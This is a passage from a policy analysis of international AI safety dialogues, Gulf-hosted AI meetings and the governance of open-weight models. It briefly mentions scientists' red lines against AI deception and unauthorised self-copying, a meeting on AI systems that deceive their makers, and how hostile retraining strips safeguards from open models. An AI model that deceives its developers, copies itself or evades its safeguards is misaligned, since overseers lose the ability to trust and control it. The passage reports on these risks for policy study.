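Critics can fairly object that a small circle produces most of these documents. All four IDAIS founders sit on the Singapore steering committee and have roles in the International AI Safety Report, Bengio as chair and Russell, Yao and Zhang as senior advisers. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* lists the 25 people who wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks, including all four founders. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. A minister who receives four warnings may think that four groups reached the same conclusion independently, when some of the people are the same.

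Ord's "remarkable agreement" may also partly reflect who was invited and who chose to attend, since researchers who think that talk of catastrophe is exaggerated are less likely to spend three days drafting a statement about it.

The circle is wider than this suggests, though. The organisers' page lists 47 people who signed at least one of the first three IDAIS statements. Eleven signed all three, including two who run the Safe AI Forum, and 27 signed only one. The International AI Safety Report also draws on people outside the circle. Its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and its writing group included Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton and well known for criticising inflated claims about AI.

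Repeat attendance also helps diplomacy. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises China's State Council, can take ideas from closed meetings to officials in Beijing because they know both sides well. The objection that these texts don't independently confirm one another is correct, but it is a poor reason to replace the participants at every meeting.

### The Gulf in the lists

People at Gulf institutions are almost absent from the published lists, except where governments choose the names.

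| List | What the people on it did | Gulf presence |
|---|---|---|
| First three IDAIS statements, 2023–2024 | Signed | None among the 47 signatories |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Commented on drafts | One contributor, from G42 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, advisory panel | Advised as nominees of governments | Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, writers and senior advisers | Wrote or advised as individuals | None |
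| International AI Safety Report 2026, industry reviewers | Reviewed a draft | G42 |

The G42 contributor in Singapore was Sreejith Balakrishnan. The industry reviewers of the International AI Safety Report include "HumAIn", but it is unclear from the name alone whether this is the Saudi company HUMAIN. The printed report names the countries on its panel but not their nominees, who are listed on its website. All these lists give affiliations, not nationalities, so a Saudi or Emirati scientist working in London would not be identifiable as Saudi or Emirati.

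Summits invite governments, and the Saudi and Emirati governments probably owe their panel seats to the Bletchley summit, where both signed the declaration. Scientists who organise dialogues mostly invite people whose work they know. The founders of IDAIS wanted to connect China with the West, and they drew on Tsinghua, Berkeley and their own former colleagues. Chinese researchers had by then published on how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions and how to test models for catastrophic risks. The Gulf's best-known AI institutes have earned their reputations by building models, and MBZUAI opened only a few years ago.

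Gulf governments also have less to gain from a research meeting on a topic such as deceptive models. They want chips, data centres and investment, which ministers and company heads can discuss at a summit.

Singapore's example suggests that a small country can take part. It has no leading frontier laboratory, but it has paid for two conferences, runs a safety institute and had two signatories in Venice. Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could afford to do the same. They could start with safety tests that work across many languages, which Casper and Mindermann say are in short supply. MBZUAI and KAUST are better placed than most institutes to write these tests for Arabic.

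The absence will matter more if governments act on the London statement. It gives special responsibility to the United States and China, and to other places with "significant AI development, deployment, and evaluation capabilities". The UAE will soon have significant development and deployment capabilities, if it doesn't already. Without researchers who can evaluate models, it would have to rely on other countries to tell it when a model was too dangerous to release.

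### Whether the talks change policy

Similar wording in a scientists' statement and an official text is, by itself, weak evidence that the scientists influenced the officials. A stronger case would show that the idea appeared first in the scientists' text and reached officials through a particular person or draft, and would give some reason to think the officials had not got it elsewhere. An official's own account of the decision would be better evidence still.

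Some official documents appeared too soon after IDAIS meetings to have been influenced by them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) discusses IDAIS statements alongside the Bletchley Declaration, and both describe risks from misuse and loss of control. But IDAIS dates its first meeting to the day before the Bletchley summit, when diplomats had presumably already settled most of the declaration. A Chinese standards committee published the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #17*), the day after the IDAIS meeting in Venice ended.

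The Beijing red lines are more likely to have influenced a government text. Two months later, the ministers at Seoul listed severe risks that included three from the scientists' list: help with chemical and biological weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves without permission. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already described some of these dangers in their 2023 safety policies, so the ministers' staff could have found them elsewhere. China did not sign the Seoul text, although its officials had heard the red lines in person.

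Some ideas in the joint statements came from China. Xue Lan led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions, published in July 2024, that called AI safety a global public good. Two months later, he and his colleagues in Venice made the phrase their headline. In 2025, the action plan from Shanghai's World AI Conference called AI itself, rather than AI safety, a public good, which is an argument for spreading the technology.

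At the July 2024 edition of that conference, Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed the yellow and red lines that the lab later put into its risk framework. The red lines came after the Beijing statement, while the yellow lines came before the Venice scientists' early-warning thresholds. Two researchers from the lab signed in Venice. The lab has since tested models against these lines, which makes this one of the clearest links between the dialogues and practical work.

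Official Chinese concern about control also predates IDAIS, so foreign scientists were not necessarily its source. In 2021 an advisory body to China's science ministry, chaired by Xue, asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by an American research institute that warns of extinction from AI, includes a call for humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments".

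The best evidence of influence concerns CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had all worked with foreign scientists on extreme risks. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, they began to want one for China. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists responded warmly. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the UN that mentioned a Chinese network. CnAISDA launched in February 2025. Its founding document described the role of such bodies as evaluation, research and standard-setting, much as the British institute had described its own work.

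This case has named people, a sequence of events and a foreign model that those people knew well. An official from China's economic planning agency also publicly confirmed the government's support in July 2025, according to Concordia AI. Even so, Singer and colleagues attributed that support mostly to the wish for a role in international talks.

Sceptics point out that the people who write China's AI rules work in different institutions from the scientists in these dialogues. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says academic debate seems to have had limited influence on policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the framework to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, and to technical bodies under it. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI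 regulator had raised loss of control and biological misuse, both subjects of the London statement. The dialogues may have contributed to this, but regulators could also have learned of these risks from their own technical staff or from the news.

A similar problem affects the most striking coincidence of 2026. Bessent described the planned US–Chinese protocol on non-state actors on 14 May, less than four weeks after the London meeting. In his CNBC interview, reposted by ClawdBytes (2026), he said China was willing to talk "because we are in the lead". ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Anthropic's Mythos model, whose abilities had upset expectations about frontier AI, with putting safety back on the agenda. Officials who had just learned what Mythos could do to computer networks did not need a scientists' statement to alarm them. Participants may have briefed them privately,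 but there is no public evidence of it.

Governments also need staff who can act on an idea. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Scientists can define what makes a model dangerous, but a government agency has to test whether a particular model meets that definition.

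### What the United States and China could discuss

Similar policies can also arise because two governments face similar problems. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such overlaps in 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people.

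Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled each passage by the risk or the type of rule it discussed. Two of them separately graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak.

The overlap was strong on transparency towards users. The US standards agency treats it as a foundation for accountability, and a Chinese safety standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. The researchers also found overlap on reliability, on consulting many kinds of organisation, and on using AI itself to improve safety. These subjects are less dramatic than the IDAIS red lines, which may make them easier for officials to raise. The two governments can discuss what developers should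 disclose to users without either admitting that its companies might lose control of a model.

The study is linked to the scientists' dialogues through Siddiqui, who works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement. Its grades depend on judgement, and the researchers did not calculate how often the graders agreed. The sample has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, although the two sets contain roughly equal numbers of relevant passages.

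The age of the documents is a bigger limitation. The researchers collected them in April 2024, and many of the American passages come from President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded.

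## Meetings hosted in the Gulf

People from Gulf institutions rarely sign scientists' statements on AI risk, but Gulf governments and institutes often host foreigners for discussions about AI. Since 2020 Riyadh has hosted three government summits on AI and two UN forums, and Abu Dhabi has hosted a conference on open-source AI, a safety meeting at two universities and a think-tank dialogue. Much of the public record of these meetings comes from the hosts' press releases, which can show who the host says attended and what text the meeting produced, but not whether a government or company behaved differently afterwards.

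### What a Gulf host can offer

Gulf hosts have money and deal regularly with both American and Chinese suppliers. Governments that hardly talk to each other will also send officials to meet in the Gulf. In February 2025, for example, American and Russian officials met in Riyadh to discuss the war in Ukraine.

Combs (2024), in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case*, recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the World Government Summit in Dubai in 2024 that the UAE would be well placed to lead discussions about a possible global watchdog for AI. His opinion was hardly impartial, because he was a guest there and OpenAI has since become a partner in the UAE's Stargate data-centre project.

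Hosts also pay for meetings. *TRENDS’ 2nd Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page from the Washington think tank CSIS about a conference in Abu Dhabi, credits the Emirati think tank TRENDS Research & Advisory with making the event possible, which is the usual way to acknowledge a sponsor. Whoever pays for a meeting normally has a large say in its theme and guest list. The UAE will have that influence on a much larger scale when it hosts the 2028 AI summit.

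### The open-source summit in Abu Dhabi

TII, the Emirati institute behind the Falcon models, held an Open-Source AI Summit on 26 and 27 November 2024. MEA Tech Watch's *Open-Source AI Summit Abu Dhabi* put the attendance at more than 300 international experts. Speakers included Philip Torr of Oxford, Armand Joulin of Google DeepMind, Michal Valko of Meta and Natalia Vassilieva of the American chip company Cerebras.

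Chinese participation is harder to confirm. TII (2024) listed Tsinghua University among the participants a month beforehand, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office did so again afterwards, but neither named anyone from Tsinghua. MEA Tech Watch's list of speakers includes nobody from a Chinese institution.

Most of the reported speeches favored openness. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, described the choice as between a model that a company controls and one that grows within a community. TII's chief AI researcher, Hakim Hacid, told Combs that a handful of people should not control AI. He also argued that many talented people lack the computing power to train a large model and need one to build on. This is a strong argument, and HUMAIN's use of a MiniMax model two years later illustrates it.

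Hacid's claim about transparency is weaker. He said users of an open model know what is happening inside it and where their data goes. They know where their data goes if they run the model on their own machines. But nobody can tell what is happening inside a model simply by reading its weights, and users don't know what the developer trained it on unless the developer tells them.

Combs covers the case against openness in one sentence, about security vulnerabilities and poor quality control, and does not attribute it to anyone at the summit. But according to MEA Tech Watch, Hacid conceded that open-source AI raises problems of control and policy that need international cooperation.

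Safety was on the official agenda, and it was urgent for the host, TII, which had signed the Seoul commitments six months earlier and had less than three months left to publish its safety framework. TII also planned to release another Falcon model by the end of the year. Google and Meta had signed the same commitments, so their researchers could have discussed with TII what to test before releasing a model's weights, but any such discussion had no public result. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's closing report mentions no declaration, working group or planned follow-up, and TII had still not published its framework at the end of 2025.

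TII had advertised the event as the "first annual" summit, but it is unclear whether a second one ever took place.

### Two meetings in one week

Abu Dhabi hosted two meetings within five days in November 2025, one on AI safety and one on technology and diplomacy. Summit 333 for AI Safety ran from 9 to 11 November at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, with part of the last day at MBZUAI, the Emirati AI university.

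*Summit 333 in Abu Dhabi highlights need for AI literacy, clearer safeguards* (Ibrahim, 2025) covers the summit's opening day. Saeed Aldhaheri of the University of Dubai warned about bias and deepfakes, and pointed to the UAE's AI Seal, which certifies that models comply with the country's ethical guidelines. Lia Lungu, a governance strategist, asked world leaders to slow down. She doubted that universal safety rules were possible and wanted developers to build governance into the systems themselves. Shadab Hussain, an engineer at the data company MathCo, replied in effect that the race would not slow down, but that countries could still create safeguards at home or with their neighbors.

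Naiyarah Hussain of AI Safety Asia made the most practical proposal. Governments would start with AI literacy and certification, then move to risk management and security, including "red-team" tests in which experts try to make a system fail. A ministry with few specialists could begin this work within a year.

None of the speakers mentioned in Ibrahim's article represented a government, a frontier developer or a Chinese institution. In Abu Dhabi, "safety" also covered a broader and less alarming set of topics than at the scientists' meeting in Shanghai four months earlier, where the main subject was AI systems that deceive their makers. Much of the first day in Abu Dhabi was about jobs and training. Ibrahim mentions no plan for a joint statement.

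TRENDS held its second annual AI dialogue on 13 November. In *TRENDS hosts global AI dialogue in Abu Dhabi, focusing on tech diplomacy*, Rasheed named speakers from CSIS, Google, OpenAI and the American security company CrowdStrike, alongside Emirati officials and academics. The main European link was GC REAIM, a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. Rasheed named no one from a Chinese institution.

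CSIS introduced the conference as building on recent partnerships between the United States and the Gulf states, which were also the subject of the first panel. Bilal Saab, who runs TRENDS' American office, said that the relationship was moving from protecting oil facilities to protecting data centres. China was discussed as a competitor. Henrietta Levin of CSIS said that the United States was pursuing artificial general intelligence with money from the capital markets, while China concentrated on quick, practical uses. However, several Chinese companies also say they are aiming for general intelligence.

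The participants recommended a global alliance to manage the risks and opportunities of new technologies, joint task forces on standards for digital resilience, and "digital embassies" (usually data centres in one country that operate under another country's law). Rasheed reports that they were unanimous, but he gives no budget, deadline or responsible body for any proposal.

### The Riyadh declarations of 2022 and 2024

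Saudi Arabia's flagship event is the Global AI Summit. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) organises it, and the first three editions took place in 2020, 2022 and 2024, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025).

The 2022 summit produced the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration. The declaration came from the Digital Cooperation Organization, a Riyadh-based group of states that promotes the digital economy. All eleven members at the time signed it, as the Digital Cooperation Organization (2022) announced: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Bahrain and Kuwait have endorsed none of the declarations from the Bletchley series, so this is a rare case of either government signing an international text on AI. The UAE, China and the United States did not sign, and Cyprus was the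 only signatory from the EU.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* describes the declaration's seven pillars, each with principles for spreading AI's benefits while "harming none". The organisation's members also promised to identify and address humanitarian problems involving AI. The declaration does not address frontier models, which is understandable because the members signed it eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

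SDAIA unveiled Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles on the same day. AAP's *The 2022 Global AI Summit Begins* (2022), a release from the organisers, calls them a "practical guide", which suggests they are advice more than law. SDAIA must have written them before the summit opened, so the foreign guests were an audience for the principles, and their visit may have set a deadline for finishing them.

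The commercial results were more numerous. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Summit*, a consultancy's summary, counted more than 40 memorandums, declarations and partnerships aimed at AI investment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GAIN Summit in Riyadh to Showcase Global Experiences on AI Use* says the 2024 summit also had a business agenda, which included how company leaders should understand AI and use it to raise production.

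A second text, called simply the Riyadh Declaration, is unrelated to the Digital Cooperation Organization. Saudi Arabia announced it in December 2024 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. Speakers at the opening ceremony included a Norwegian state secretary, the head of ICANN (the California-based body that coordinates internet addresses), and Gong Ke, a Chinese engineer who spoke for the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (Digital Watch, *IGF 2024 Opening Ceremony*).

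The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) announced the declaration on the first day of the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, in *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024), so attendees can't have negotiated it there. The full text, MCIT's *Riyadh Declaration* (2024), ends with the words "Adopted in Riyadh" but doesn't identify who adopted it and has no list of signatories. By its own terms, it is aspirational and not legally binding. The forum published its own conclusions separately, in the *Riyadh IGF Messages*.

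The section on AI risk covers discrimination, false content and gaps between national rules. To address these, the ministry proposed a "cohesive international oversight framework" with shared standards, audits and transparency. The proposal is ambitious but does not specify who would run the framework or which systems it would cover. Weapons, loss of control and open models do not come up. The declaration's most concrete goal is for everyone in the world to have access to a secure digital identity by 2030.

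SDAIA moved the fourth Global AI Summit from 15 to 17 September 2026 to 7 to 9 September 2027. According to MENA Startup Digest's *SDAIA Reschedules Fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027*, SDAIA said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more time to discuss the program because AI was developing so quickly. Riyadh still hosted a large AI meeting, UNESCO's ethics forum, from 14 to 17 September 2026.

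### UNESCO's forum in September 2026

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has held its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI since 2022. Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum through SDAIA, together with the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), which is also in Riyadh.

About 60 ministers and international representatives took part. A closed ministerial session ended on 15 September with a joint statement in favour of "ethical, safe and sustainable" AI. According to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the participants wanted countries to keep building on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and wanted UNESCO to give its members more help with national strategies. They also wanted particular attention paid to developing countries, especially in Africa, and narrower gaps in access to AI infrastructure. Governments had set out much the same priorities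 in New Delhi and Geneva earlier in the year.

It isn't clear which governments endorsed the statement. allAfrica's article relies on the Saudi state news agency and names no country except the host. Alyaum's *بيان دولي من الرياض يدعو لتعزيز التعاون في تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which carries the Saudi agency's own report, presents the text as a joint statement by Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE. The ministers may all have endorsed it, but without a list of those who did, nobody can hold a particular government to it. There is also no public evidence that Chinese, American or European ministers attended.

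The speeches dealt with risk more directly than the reported parts of the statement. UNESCO's deputy head, Åsa Regnér, said governance was struggling to keep pace with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Xinhua's Arabic report, *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), adds that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecoms agency, spoke of growing worries about safety and about oversight of AI's increasing abilities. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said these worries called for policies that governments can carry out and effective tools to manage risk.

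Alghamdi then listed what Saudi Arabia had done at home: a data protection law in 2021, the ethics principles of 2022, which he said were consistent with UNESCO's Recommendation, and a national framework for managing AI risk in 2026. His list is the best evidence from any of the Gulf meetings of an international norm turning into domestic rules. But it is the host's own account, and it doesn't show whether any Saudi developer has changed a model or delayed a release as a result. HUMAIN's planned release of the weights of humain-m3, its Arabic model, would be a good test of the new framework.

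### Brokering in Geneva

The UAE has also tried this role abroad. On 10 July 2025 its telecoms regulator, Majed Al Mesmar, and France's special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, co-chaired the AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva. This one-day event was part of AI for Good, a UN conference that drew more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries. The Geneva event is separate from the UN Global Dialogue, which first met in 2026.

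The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out ten points, most of which concern inclusion, training, transparency and the environment. In the ninth, the co-chairs wrote that governing large models and the computing power behind them becomes more important as the models grow more capable, and they asked for "robust risk assessments". That is firmer than anything in the New Delhi declaration seven months later. The co-chairs did not distinguish between closed and open models.

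It is also somewhat at odds with the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, who said in Geneva a year later that governments should pay less attention to individual models and more to whole systems. But the 2025 text is only a co-chairs' summary.

Al Mesmar and Bouverot had few differences to resolve, and their task was far easier than mediating between the United States and China would be. France and the UAE had both signed the Paris declaration that February and had agreed to build an AI campus together.

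### The dispute over neutral hosts

Critics say that Gulf governments hold these meetings mainly for prestige and investment, and much less to develop rules. The hosts' publicity supports the claim about prestige. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum* presented the choice of Riyadh as a sign of growing international confidence in the kingdom's standing. The culture minister made the same point in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia’s Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*, and Hassan (2026), in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*, reported it from ICAIRE the day after the forum ended. The investment deals of 2022 support the claim about investment.

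Most hosts want prestige and investment. France used the Paris summit to announce AI investments, and Britain openly promoted its role as host of the Bletchley summit. A government can host for selfish reasons and still produce a useful text, so the vagueness of the Gulf texts is a better criticism than the hosts' motives.

The objection about repression is more serious. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her Twitter posts, though the authorities released her in 2025. The UAE arrested its best-known human rights campaigner, Ahmed Mansoor, in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years, also for online posts. Local critics therefore can't safely say at a conference that the host breaks its own AI principles, and foreign campaigners may stay away or keep quiet.

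This affects the content of the meetings. UNESCO's Recommendation says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance. The ministers in Riyadh endorsed the Recommendation, but allAfrica's account of their statement doesn't mention surveillance, and Gulf governments consider live biometric surveillance essential to internal security. The 2024 Riyadh Declaration presents the Saudi interior ministry's digital identity platform, Absher, as a benchmark for other governments. Human rights groups had criticised Absher in 2019 because men could use it to control whether women in their families travelled abroad. The declaration also calls for policies against misinformation, which is reasonable in itself but alarming in countries where courts imprison people for what they post.

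The objection is more serious for an ethics forum than for a closed technical meeting. Twenty specialists can compare tests of AI models' cyberattack abilities without a free local press, but they need to trust that the host isn't listening. A state with a reputation for surveillance may find it hard to reassure them.

Defenders of the Gulf hosts reply that few other places can seat all sides. The record so far gives this only modest support:

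| Meeting | From China | From the United States | From Europe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation Organization, Riyadh, 2022 | No signatory | No signatory | Cyprus | Declaration with 11 signatories |
| Open-Source AI Summit, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Tsinghua, but no named speaker | Meta, Google DeepMind, Cerebras | Oxford | No known text |
| Internet Governance Forum, Riyadh, 2024 | Gong Ke, for an engineers' federation | ICANN | Norwegian government | Saudi declaration, plus the forum's own messages |
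| Summit 333, Abu Dhabi, 2025 (opening day) | Nobody named | Nobody clearly identified | Nobody clearly identified | No known text |
| TRENDS dialogue, Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Nobody named | CSIS, Google, OpenAI, CrowdStrike | Dutch-founded commission on military AI | Recommendations |
| UNESCO forum, Riyadh, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Joint statement |

The open-source summit probably came closest to having all sides present, but it was a meeting of researchers. There is no public sign that American and Chinese officials discussed dangerous models with each other at any of these events. They may have done so privately, since private contact is one of the main things a neutral host can provide.

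Other places also play this role. Singapore has twice gathered researchers from American and Chinese companies, and the two countries' governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024 and Manhattan in 2026. Western guests also attend Shanghai's AI conference. Asharq Al-Awsat's coverage of the July 2025 event lists Bouverot, Geoffrey Hinton and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the speakers.

Gulf capitals have an advantage over Singapore with one group, senior American officials and executives, who already visit for chip and data-centre deals. A day of safety talks would add little to their trip. Chinese guests are now harder to attract, because the UAE and Qatar have joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and a meeting like the TRENDS dialogue gives a Chinese official little reason to think the venue is neutral. A host in Abu Dhabi could begin to change that by inviting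 both a Chinese and an American institution to help set the agenda.

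## Why open-weight models are hard to govern jointly

Nobody can recall published copies of an open-weight model or keep their safeguards in place, and American and Chinese officials would have to work around this if a Gulf state hosted talks on such models. People also build new models from published ones and release those too, often in another country, so an agreement that binds only the original developer would not cover the later models.

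There is also little time to react. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann put open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a newer estimate, made by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber abilities. Most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin's examples are GLM 5.3 from Zhipu, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even skeptical observers rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026, which also suggests a gap of roughly half a year.

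By the British estimate, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January would appear in a freely downloadable model between May and August. AI summits have been six months to a year apart, and the next gap is longer than a year. Governments that want a say in the release of such a model need a rule in place beforehand.

### How good the technical safeguards are

The contributors to the Singapore Consensus want more work on five kinds of protection, which are at very different stages.

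Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard. Before training starts, the developer removes documents on topics such as how to make a virus more dangerous, so the model never learns the material and an attacker cannot recover it from the model. Casper and Mindermann call this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. They cite a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, in which a model trained on filtered data was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models with safeguards added after training.

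The filtered model withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of biological-threat text. That is a good result, but the attack used little computing power. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so for a model with 7 billion parameters the attack needed about 1.3 × 10^19 calculations, which one modern data-centre chip can run in less than a day. A determined group could use much more computing power. The model could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

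Filtering training data probably works better against biological risks than against hacking. A model trained without virology protocols is still useful for most purposes, but finding a software flaw takes the same skills as fixing one, and no developer will remove programming from the training data. The scientists at the London meeting recommended filtering only for biological risks.

"Machine unlearning" is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A reliable method would save developers from training the model again from scratch. So far, the best methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. That is a short training run, so unlearning alone is not enough to justify publishing a dangerous model.

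Worst-case testing is easier to start now. Before releasing a model, the developer trains a private copy to do harm. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and found that the harmful copy was still weaker than o3, a closed model it already offered. Casper and Mindermann say that such tests are uncommon and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A treaty could require the test next year, but the signatories would still have to decide how hard a developer must try to make the copy harmful for the test to count.

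The other two protections work after release. Tracing tools would show which model a harmful copy came from and what the copy had done. These tools are mostly a research goal. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), which defends open weights, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace. Social resilience means preparing for misuse by patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing reports of serious incidents. People already know how to do much of this, and the main obstacles are money and adoption. Social resilience also helps against models that are already public, including those from countries that sign no agreement.

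### What the parties require

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares European, American, Chinese and British policy and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. The table also covers the Gulf states and China's draft rules of October 2026.

| | Policy on open weights | Duties before publication | When stricter rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act lightens the load for open-source models | Copyright policy and a summary of training content | Above 10^25 training calculations, or if the Commission designates the model |
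| China | Leaders promote open source, and the advisory AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 lists its risks | Registration of certain technology exports | If the model contains technology on the draft control list |
| United States | Federal policy has encouraged open models since 2025 | None in federal statute | No federal threshold |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | State-backed institutes publish models | No known rule specific to weights | Left to general guidance and developers' own policies |

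Under the EU's AI Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They lose this exemption if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. They must then also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The threshold could miss some important models. Kimi K2, Kimi K3's predecessor, was one of the strongest open models of 2025, but training it took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a third of the threshold. This estimate is based on the 32 billion parameters it uses for each token and the 15.5 trillion tokens it was trained on. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but it has to notice the model first, and by then the weights may have been public for weeks.

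In China, the technical committee behind Framework 2.0 warned in September 2025 that flaws in an open base model spread to models built on it, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Abroad, however, Chinese diplomats presented cheap open models as a public good. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds both ideas in Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in July 2026. The first of Xi's four points was openness, and the second was awareness of risk and keeping AI controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

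On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Xinhua reports that the draft would prohibit the export of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. But publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for near-automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. WAICO members would get easier terms for some exports, which would benefit Oman but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

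Companies had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, although the public could comment on the draft until 15 November (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A week after the announcement, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several recent and forthcoming models for open release and overseas licensing (Yicai, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that DeepSeek had also cleared the controls.

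This makes China the only party in the table whose national government registers open releases as exports. The registration seems unlikely to be a safety check, since MiniMax finished within a week and its notice mentions no test. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need an export licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers in Riyadh, but would get near-automatic approval to publish a restricted model for the whole world. That makes sense as industrial policy, but preventing misuse would require stricter control of the public release.

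The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models, but a year later officials were discussing sanctions on Chinese developers. Congress has passed no law on publishing weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

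### What counts as open source

These rules use different meanings of "open source", so two governments could sign the same statement on open-source AI but have different models in mind.

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires detailed information about the training data and a licence that lets people use the system for any purpose. To qualify for the EU exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, but only a summary of the training content. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and share the model, and developers who charge for it generally lose the exemption. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let a licence forbid uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate, but the Open Source Initiative does not accept such limits.

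Three Emirati Falcon models were all called open, but their licence terms differed. In 2023 TII briefly asked businesses for a 10% royalty on revenue above $1 million from Falcon-40B, then dropped the royalty and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Later that year, it required companies to get permission before selling access to the larger Falcon 180B as a hosted service. Falcon 3, from December 2024, has a permissive licence with an acceptable-use policy. The original Falcon-40B terms and the Falcon 180B licence would fail both the Open Source Initiative's test and the European one. Falcon 3 fails the first and might pass the second.

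Other Gulf institutions have used Apache 2.0 itself, including for Jais, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi, and a small preview version of the Saudi model ALLaM. Chinese licences vary as well. Moonshot requires products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the Kimi K2 name. Although Meta's Llama 4 models are often called open source, their licence excludes people and companies based in the EU.

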